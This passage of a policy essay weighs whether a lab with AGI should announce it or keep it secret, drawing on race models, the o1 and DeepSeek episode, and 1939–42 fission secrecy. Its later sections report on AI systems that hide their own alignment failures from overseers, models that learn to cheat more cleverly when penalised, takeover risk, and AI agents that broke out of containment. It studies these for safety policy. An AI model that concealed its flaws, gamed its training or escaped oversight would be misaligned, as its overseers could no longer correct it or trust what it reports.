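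A lab that has built AGI can't choose the safest row of the table. The 2013 paper could describe AI researchers as effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A lab with a working system knows much more. Its choice is roughly between the second and third rows, and which of those is safer depends on the assumptions.

### When luck plays a part

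The most important assumption in Armstrong's model is that the team with the highest score always wins. Even a team that is ahead by a thousandth of a point is certain to win, so when two teams are nearly level, each can gain a great deal by cutting a little more safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which luck also affects who wins. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the probability that the first state wins is exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is a parameter they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 82% if *m* is 5 and 95% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches Armstrong's two-team model.

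Making capabilities public lowers the risk when states discover they are far apart, because they compete less, but raises it when they discover they are close, because they cut corners to win. On balance, it raises the risk in highly decisive races and lowers it in less decisive ones. In the paper's main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it.

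Luck makes a race between two equally capable rivals safer. At maximum enmity, the model's equations give each of them a safety level of 2/*m*, up to 1, where a higher *m* means a more decisive race with less room for luck. Both choose a safety level of 0.1 when *m* = 20 and 0.4 when *m* = 5. When *m* = 2, they take every precaution, because cutting corners no longer raises their chance of winning enough to justify the danger.

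When each state knows only its own capability, safety improves more slowly as luck becomes more important. A weak state doesn't know whether its rival is out of reach, so it keeps taking risks. Luck also makes this reckless state more likely to win.

A decisiveness of 6 is still fairly high. In the example, the average gap in capability is 0.48, and at *m* = 6 a leader with that advantage would win about 95% of the time if both sides were equally careful. Public knowledge can therefore be the safer option even in a race that the stronger side usually wins. But the figure of 6 comes from one example, where the risks under public and private knowledge are nearly equal even without luck. With the same values of µ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas put both just under 50%.

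Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's tests can cause a disaster, not just the winner's system. Each side then benefits less from its own caution and so takes less care, which raises the risk whatever the competitors know.

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the race to AGI. The paper predicts that it will be low when researchers are searching among many possible ideas, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. It gives the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the US to forecast how long the work would take. If a lab reached AGI by using known methods with more chips, its rivals can probably see how to follow, and the rest of the race may be highly decisive. If it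 relied on an idea that nobody else has, its rivals face a much more uncertain search.

### What announcing a lead would do

In both models, the competition ends when someone builds the system, and the winner has already chosen its safety level by then. If the competition ends with AGI, a lab that has built it can no longer reduce the danger by announcing it or keeping it secret. The models are relevant only if a more important step lies ahead, such as building superintelligence or deploying AGI throughout the economy.

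Suppose such a step remains, and the lab has a capability of 0.9 in a two-team race with µ = 1 and maximum enmity. Under Armstrong's formulas, the lab chooses a safety level of 0.45 if each team knows only its own capability. If both capabilities become public, the lab's safety level equals its lead, so it falls to 0.2 against a rival at 0.7 and rises to 0.7 against a rival at 0.2. Public knowledge raises safety only if the lead is more than 0.45, which means the rival is less than half as capable as the lab. At an enmity of 0.5, the lead only has to exceed 0.3.

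These numbers measure how careful the leader can be, but the lead's effect on the laggard depends on enmity. In a perfectly decisive race, the laggard's safety is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. With enmity of 0.5, a laggard that is 0.3 behind chooses safety of 0.3, and one that is at least 0.5 behind chooses 0.5, so the laggard is more careful when the lead is large. With enmity of 1, it takes no precautions however far behind it is, because it gains nothing if it loses and no disaster follows.

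This recklessness does no harm if the laggard always loses, but it matters once luck can decide the race. Solving Emery-Xu's equations for public capabilities, maximum enmity and *m* = 5 gives the following:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
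| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 62% | 55% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 80% | 17% | 0% |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes more careful and its bitter rival becomes less careful. The race still gets safer overall because the more careful side is more likely to win. But with a lead of 1, most of the remaining danger comes from the one race in five that the rival wins.

Other work also suggests that a large lead may not make a hostile rival more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which the laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up, if it is weak or the two sides are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work from 2021 in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

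There is also a little evidence from people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed 338 participants who played a simplified AI race in pairs. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it increased her own risk of a setback if she won or tied. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players were not significantly safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

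In exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, and players who were ahead fewer, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The experiment didn't compare openness with secrecy, because the players could see each other's moves, and the danger fell only on the player who took the risk. I would treat the experiment as modest support for the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks.

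A lab might improve safety more by reducing its rivals' enmity than by impressing them with its lead. If a rival expects a share of the benefits, a smaller lead is enough for full safety. An announcement with a binding commitment to share the benefits could therefore be safer than one without it.

Neither model covers the announcement a lab would make. In the public case, everybody knows everybody's capability, but a lab that announces its AGI reveals only its own. Its rivals then know whether they are close, while the lab still has to guess. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work, since their model takes what each side knows as given. The model therefore also omits the effect of racing on what developers disclose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for competitors to cooperate on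 safety research.

### Bluffs about capability

In these models, a lab's capabilities are either hidden or known, and no lab can lie about them. A real lab can exaggerate a small lead to discourage its rivals, or play down a large one to avoid alarming them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example of a bluff that failed. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev's government hoped that the United States would give up the race, but the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

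The authors explain this as a case of private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes more risks. They suggest that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real capabilities. But the case is evidence against relying on a large lead to calm a rival, because American officials raced even though they believed they were far behind.

By contrast, nobody could dismiss the satellite Sputnik as a boast. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and the United States, which had not treated its own satellite as urgent, launched one less than four months later. The paper uses this as its example of a close race that public knowledge intensified. Its example of successful secrecy is South Africa's nuclear programme, which assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases make the model's predictions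 easier to picture, but they are weak tests of it, because they were chosen as illustrations and the countries' circumstances differed in many other ways.

If a lab with a secret AGI truthfully claims a large lead, rivals have good reason to discount the claim unless they can check it, because a bluffing lab would say the same thing. A demonstration that persuades them may also help them catch up.

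### Races without a finish

The teams in Armstrong's model and the states in Emery-Xu's choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can respond to what a rival does. In a longer race, a developer might hold back because it expects its rival to speed up if it speeds up itself. This works only if the rival can see what the developer is doing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' maximum speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by staying level with safety research. Whether pacing can last depends mainly on how likely disaster is. If the risk is low, a firm gains from racing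 whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high enough, pacing is stable even when each firm hides its work.

Secrecy matters when the danger is intermediate. Suppose a firm can hide its internal models for six months, which is within Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. If one firm secretly races while its rival keeps pace with safety research, it will be three months of full-speed work ahead when the rival finds out. The rival can start racing then, but it can't take back the lead. The longer firms can hide their progress, the more tempting it is to race secretly, and beyond some delay they stop keeping pace with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator.

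This reverses Armstrong's conclusion for intermediate danger, because developers who know a rival's progress can now punish a broken agreement. The disagreement is partly about whether AGI developers have time to respond to each other. If one firm could reach a decisive advantage within weeks, its rival's threat to speed up would not deter it, and the one-shot models would be more accurate.

Faster detection isn't always better, even in a continuing race. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that must decide when to stop developing for good. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster is certain. But if each firm also has a moderate suspicion that its rival is the type that never stops, faster detection can initially make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof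 that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Speeding up detection further solves the problem. A lab might therefore do harm by revealing a little more about its work, even when revealing it almost immediately would do good.

### Safety work that isn't just a cost

The race models also assume that every bit of safety slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong's paper, a commenter objected that AI systems may need some kinds of safety to work at all. An AI system that ignores instructions, for example, is both less safe and less useful.

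This objection is easy to add to the model. Suppose safety work improves performance enough to offset half of the performance it sacrifices. At maximum enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. This is as valuable as halving the rival's enmity. It helps less with precautions that have no commercial use, such as a long pause to check whether a system is deceiving its testers.

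In Armstrong's model, sharing safety knowledge can leave the leader's safety unchanged or even lower it. If the leader discovers a technique that gives any system safety of 0.5 without slowing it down, and has a lead of 0.3, then at maximum enmity it can use that lead to add another 0.3 and reach 0.8. It can do this whether or not it shares the technique, because a rival that has the technique has no reason to go below 0.5. At enmity of 0.5, sharing makes things worse. A leader that keeps the technique to itself can choose full safety, but one that shares it must drop to 0.8 to stay ahead of a rival that has also become faster.

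This result assumes that the loser is harmless. If the laggard might win by luck, or could cause a disaster with its own system after losing, it matters a great deal that its safety is at least 0.5 rather than zero. A dangerous laggard seems more realistic for AGI, since several companies may soon run similar systems, and this supports Bostrom's view that labs should usually share safety techniques.

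A leader could also share some discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds that this bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Paying the laggard to stay out is less reliable, because once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, foreseeing this, won't agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard capable of rejoining the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

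When even ordinary advances in AI are valuable and the stakes of being first are high, a bargain between the leader and a laggard works only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. A lab that proves it has an enormous lead may therefore persuade its rivals both that they can't win and that it doesn't need to offer them a deal.

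## The case for keeping the result secret

The argument for silence has four premises:

1. Disclosure would speed rivals up.
2. Silence would preserve a lead long enough to matter.
3. The lab can keep the secret.
4. The lab would use its lead to make the system safe.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. In practice they depend on each other, since a leak in the first month would also shorten the lead.

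### What OpenAI gave away with o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI published two graphs showing that o1's score on a mathematics contest rose with more of this training and with the time it spent on each problem. The company also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but withheld the training data, the scoring method and the size of the model. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, partly because the company wanted to protect its competitive advantage.

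Ten weeks after OpenAI announced its reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own. It published the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, along with the model's weights and a paper on the method. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek had come close to US frontier models in some respects, at lower cost.

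It is hard to tell how much the announcement helped. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, and Reuters had been reporting on OpenAI's project under its code names since November 2023. The method behind R1 was also simpler than many outsiders had guessed. DeepSeek checked the model's final answers automatically and rewarded the reasoning that led to correct ones. It reported that two more elaborate techniques, scoring each step and searching through many possible next steps, had not worked well. Rivals could not tell from OpenAI's announcement which of these approaches was right. Its main value to them was probably the evidence in the two graphs that more reinforcement learning would keep improving the model.

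That kind of hint is most useful when the missing ingredient is cheap to try. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000, not counting the base model it already had. But if a lab reached AGI by spending $100 billion on chips, a rival with a tenth of the money couldn't follow just by reading the announcement.

The publication of R1 also affected companies that were ahead of DeepSeek. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would bring forward some releases. A disclosure can therefore speed up leaders as well as followers, even when the disclosed model isn't the best in the world.

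### Whether rivals need the news

Kokotajlo once believed that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless, and expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. One reply is that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the US bomb project, so an announcement could be news to a US competitor or a developer of open models. If it included internal test scores and accounts of how staff use the system, it could show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money for it. Kokotajlo's defenders answer that people in the industry and their investors already mostly know what is going on.

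His change of mind weakens the case for hiding the existence of AGI much more than the case for hiding how the lab built it, because even a company that is already racing as hard as it can could use a hint about the method.

The best estimates of how much followers gain from leaders concern access to the leaders' models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. The calculation comes largely from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese labs make up 6.5 of those months through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

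To distill a model, a follower must be able to query it. ChinaTalk points out that if US labs held each new model back for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But a lab could announce its AGI and still prevent distillation by giving outsiders no access. The first premise is therefore well supported for giving access, plausible for publishing the method, and doubtful for announcing that the system exists.

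### How far behind the rivals are

Secrecy is valuable only for the time it adds to the lab's lead. If a rival would catch up in six months if the lab announced its result and in eight if it didn't, secrecy gains the lab two months.

Several groups have estimated how far behind the followers are. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later comparison limited to hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested models on hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Amodei gave his own estimates in an essay of 30 November 2026, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

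| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Chinese and American models | About 7 months, or 9 counting unreleased models | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese and American models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, in WPXI |
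| Leading American companies | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei, in WPXI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But AISI warned that the result did not predict whether they would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI and its American counterpart then tested a newer open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading US models at attacking software.

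These figures probably understate the leads. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. Most estimates also count from a model's release date. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because US companies often keep their best models private for a while, whereas Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

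A lab with a secret AGI has more to fear from other American companies than from Chinese ones, because the American companies are closer behind and also have unreleased models. A nine-month lead over its nearest Chinese rival would leave time for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example, but a three-month lead over an American rival would not. So the second premise depends heavily on whether the lab would mind being overtaken by another American company.

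Faster research would not by itself lengthen the lead of a lab with AGI. Suppose the lab is four months ahead and its AGI doubles the pace of its work. By the time the rival builds its own AGI, the lab has done what would once have taken eight months. The rival can now cover the same ground in four months because it also works twice as fast, so the lab is still four months ahead. The lab can do twice as much safety work in that time if it uses the AGI for safety.

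### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret before any government told them to. Weart reconstructed the story in *Scientists with a secret* from their letters and from interviews.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one reaction set off others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found the idea of secrecy alien.

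News of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons, reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

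On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He explained that a chain reaction might make extremely dangerous bombs possible, and said he would send a cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, about a job for a refugee, and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. The French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

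Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay publication. When Fermi heard of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

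Another physicist in Szilard's circle, Victor Weisskopf, then cabled Joliot's group with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

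Joliot refused to join a pact to withhold publication. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected manuscripts circulating in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all.

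The Americans published too, and in April Joliot's group printed an estimate of the number Szilard had wanted to hide. Within days, scientists in Germany were writing to their government about nuclear energy and explosives. The French had feared being overtaken because they believed laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. A lab that has to guess how close its rivals are could easily overestimate their progress too.

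### What the later censorship achieved

American physicists organised a more complete system of censorship in 1940. According to karvind in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, the *Physical Review* agreed to withhold significant advances in fission research, and the paper announcing plutonium did not appear until after the war.

By then it was too late to hide the idea of a bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, 1986) describes the possibility as common knowledge in 1939. The censors could still protect the unpublished discoveries that Weart lists, including the facts that a reactor can produce plutonium and that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb was feasible.

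The most valuable of these secrets may have been a finding about graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite would work. Szilard urged them not to publish, and this time Fermi reluctantly agreed. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because their sample contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies later sabotaged.

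If Fermi and Anderson had published, the Germans would have had good reason to question Bothe's result. But the historian Mark Walker found that German officials knew impurities might explain the result and judged purer graphite too expensive. Katja Grace studied the episode for lessons for people worried about AI. She concluded, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell behind for other reasons.

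The censorship also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to the secret work. In 1942, while serving in the army, he looked through foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flyorov had another reason to be suspicious. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had announced in the *Physical Review* the important discovery that uranium can split spontaneously, and no American responded, as JF Ptak Science Books recounts.

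The Wilson Center attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 and early 1943 to both pressure from his scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project, so Flyorov's letter was not the only cause. Still, Flyorov worked out the central secret in a library. To avoid the same mistake, an AI lab would have to keep publishing ordinary papers and releasing ordinary models while it hid its best work.

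Ord (2022) advises against using the history of the bomb as a guide, since a new technology need not develop the same way. One difference is that a lab with AGI would have to protect the file containing the model from theft, as well as keep its discoveries secret. The physicists were hiding facts about nature, which any well-equipped laboratory could discover.

### Ways out of an AI company

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and could be carried on a portable drive. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the security of its weights, though Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

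Employees can also take documents or ideas. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and copied more than 500 of them over the next year. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023. Most ideas move between companies legally, because California does not enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. ChinaTalk reports that research ideas also spread at house parties in San Francisco.

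Companies copy AI models through their outputs on a very large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had used about 16 million exchanges to learn from Claude, and ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences mainly hide a model's reasoning, so a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code and most of the steps Claude takes.

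If a lab gives nobody access to its AGI, outsiders can't copy the AGI's skills directly from its outputs. But an unused AGI earns no money, so a lab that needs revenue will be tempted to train its public products on the AGI's outputs, and customers can then copy some of the AGI's skills from those products.

Computing demand is harder to interpret. Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts might notice that a company has far more computing power than its public products seem to need. But the photographs can't show whether the chips are serving customers or secretly running thousands of AI researchers.

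AGI might make secrecy easier. A small group of people could direct a workforce of AI systems that can't resign or meet a reporter, and the lab could record everything the systems write. This assumes that the lab can contain them. An AGI that broke out, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026, could reveal its own existence.

Staff remain the most likely source of a leak. Mills's sources were willing to talk about unreleased models that nobody had acknowledged as AGI. A lab might keep the details of its method secret for months, as the physicists did with the graphite result, but it probably couldn't hide for that long that it had something extraordinary.

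### What the lab would do with its lead

Even a well-kept secret is useful only if the lab has a plan for the time it gains. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, raises this problem for people who want the United States to beat China to AGI. Suppose the United States wins by a year or two and shows off the result, and China then begins a crash programme. The United States could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking, seek international approval for air strikes, buy China off by sharing the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China's systems arrive. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and he thinks asking the AGI for a better plan won't help if the only workable plans are ones the winner has already rejected.

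A lab that keeps its AGI secret delays rivals' crash programmes, but it still has to answer Gwern's question when the secret comes out. It could finish making its system safe and then publish, but a rival could still build an unsafe one. To protect people from that, the lab would have to share its safety techniques or gain enough power to stop the rival. If it plans to share the techniques, it needs secrecy only until they are ready.

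There is some evidence that a leading lab would give up part of its lead for safety. Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment. If its American rivals are only a few months behind, these steps give up a significant part of its lead.

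Other evidence makes the sacrifice look smaller. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that worked at double speed but stopped completely for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, and Anthropic is delaying only one stage of its work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that a leading company can do more to pull others towards good safety practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

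It is also unclear when a lab would decide that its lead was large enough to slow down and work on safety. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined implied that a larger lead is always better. A lab that thinks this way would keep using its AGI to extend its lead and never begin the safety work. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks for the missing details, namely which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts.

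Before it builds AGI, a secretive lab could answer those questions in writing by specifying the safety work it would do, the tests that would show the work was finished, and the date on which it would tell outsiders if the tests still failed. Without such a plan, the fourth premise depends on the good intentions of the people in charge. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Zvi considers that line conclusive in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

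## The case against secrecy

A lab that keeps its AGI secret to make it safe asks everyone else to trust a few people to do the safety work well and then to use their power decently. In the April 2025 AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the safety work would probably fail and that nobody should have that much power.

### Kokotajlo's argument

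Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will expect publicity to cause a backlash and general chaos, and will want their enemies at home and abroad to know nothing. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. Kokotajlo expects that AGI projects will be able to keep the secret, unless the AGI has to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

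While the secret lasts, the AGI works on its own successors. A few dozen employees have to find out whether it is aligned, and an equally small group of executives and government officials reads their reports and decides which warnings to act on. This second group might have to decide, for example, whether to rebuild the system so that people could follow its thinking, even though this would take a long time, weaken the system and possibly not work. It might also have to decide whether the system should always obey the company, or refuse and alert outsiders if the company's leaders become corrupt. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and did calculations to settle the question. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments about AGI, with fewer calculations and more speculation.

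He then divides alignment failures into two kinds. Most are visible, so the team can correct them. But some lead the system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single failure of this second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects at least a few such failures if development is hurried and largely automated. He compares AGI with SpaceX's rockets, which have exploded despite detailed simulations based on well-understood physics. SpaceX's engineers can see an explosion and learn from it, but a lab would learn nothing from a failure that its system had hidden.

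Kokotajlo concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that its owners believe is aligned. His rough odds for the outcomes are little help because they add up to 95% and include two categories he never defines. The possibility of hidden failures has better support. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, argues in his 2026 lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A team that fixes the failures it can see may therefore be left with hidden ones. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will do better.

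Even a perfectly aligned AGI would leave its owners with unprecedented power. They could instruct it to help them take over the US government. Kokotajlo also describes a less dramatic abuse of power, by leaders who may have started with good intentions. They might fear that a court would try them for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up power, so they would ask the AGI how to avoid a trial.

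Kokotajlo expects AGI much sooner than some other researchers do. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave around 20%. But Kokotajlo's argument about secrecy concerns what a lab should do once it has AGI, whenever that happens.

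### When the president already knows

An employee who thinks the secret project is dangerous could alert the government. Kokotajlo expects the project's leaders to preempt this by telling the White House first. A whistleblower might alarm a president who knew nothing into shutting the project down. But if the leaders had already told the president that the technology was dangerous, powerful and at risk of theft by China, he would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

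The president would also struggle to find out that the whistleblower was right. He couldn't evaluate the safety evidence himself, and he would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them might leak. Meanwhile, the White House could help the company tighten its security and discredit anyone who spoke out. Kokotajlo thinks probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval.

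The argument that a whistleblower wouldn't be believed is weaker if several employees speak at once, because two dozen people are harder to dismiss as traitors than one. Congress could also question them in public. But it can't stop a private lab by refusing to fund it, which is what the leaders of the Manhattan Project feared Congress would do to them. Legal protection might let a whistleblower keep her job but still not persuade anyone to believe her.

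A lab that wants to inform the government should therefore tell more than one part of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that when companies can't publish information about their models, they share it with officials, independent auditors and legislators from every major party. A president could still ignore the warning, but other people outside the company would also have heard it.

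### The disclosures Kokotajlo wants

Kokotajlo proposes that company leaders publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, and that companies or governments then adopt reporting rules that a company would have to break to do so. Once a model reached a certain score on agreed benchmarks, the company would publish its internal models' best results on every important measure of capability, though Kokotajlo doesn't want it to publish their weights. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems aren't endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking for approval.

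The most demanding proposal is to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model the company uses internally. The researchers would look for misalignment and do their own alignment research, and the company would monitor them heavily. Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the systems. The same small group would still make the decisions, but more people would know what it was deciding and could object.

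His group later asked for much more in *Plan A*, its July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the plan would let everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Under such an agreement, each side could object to the other's dangerous research. A lab that opened its research this way without an agreement would reveal its own methods and learn nothing about its rivals.

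### How much ten reviewers add

Suppose a secret AGI has a fatal flaw, and each person who reviews the system has a 30% chance of finding it. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%. With ten independent reviewers, that chance rises to about 97%, so showing the system to seven more people would be an excellent precaution.

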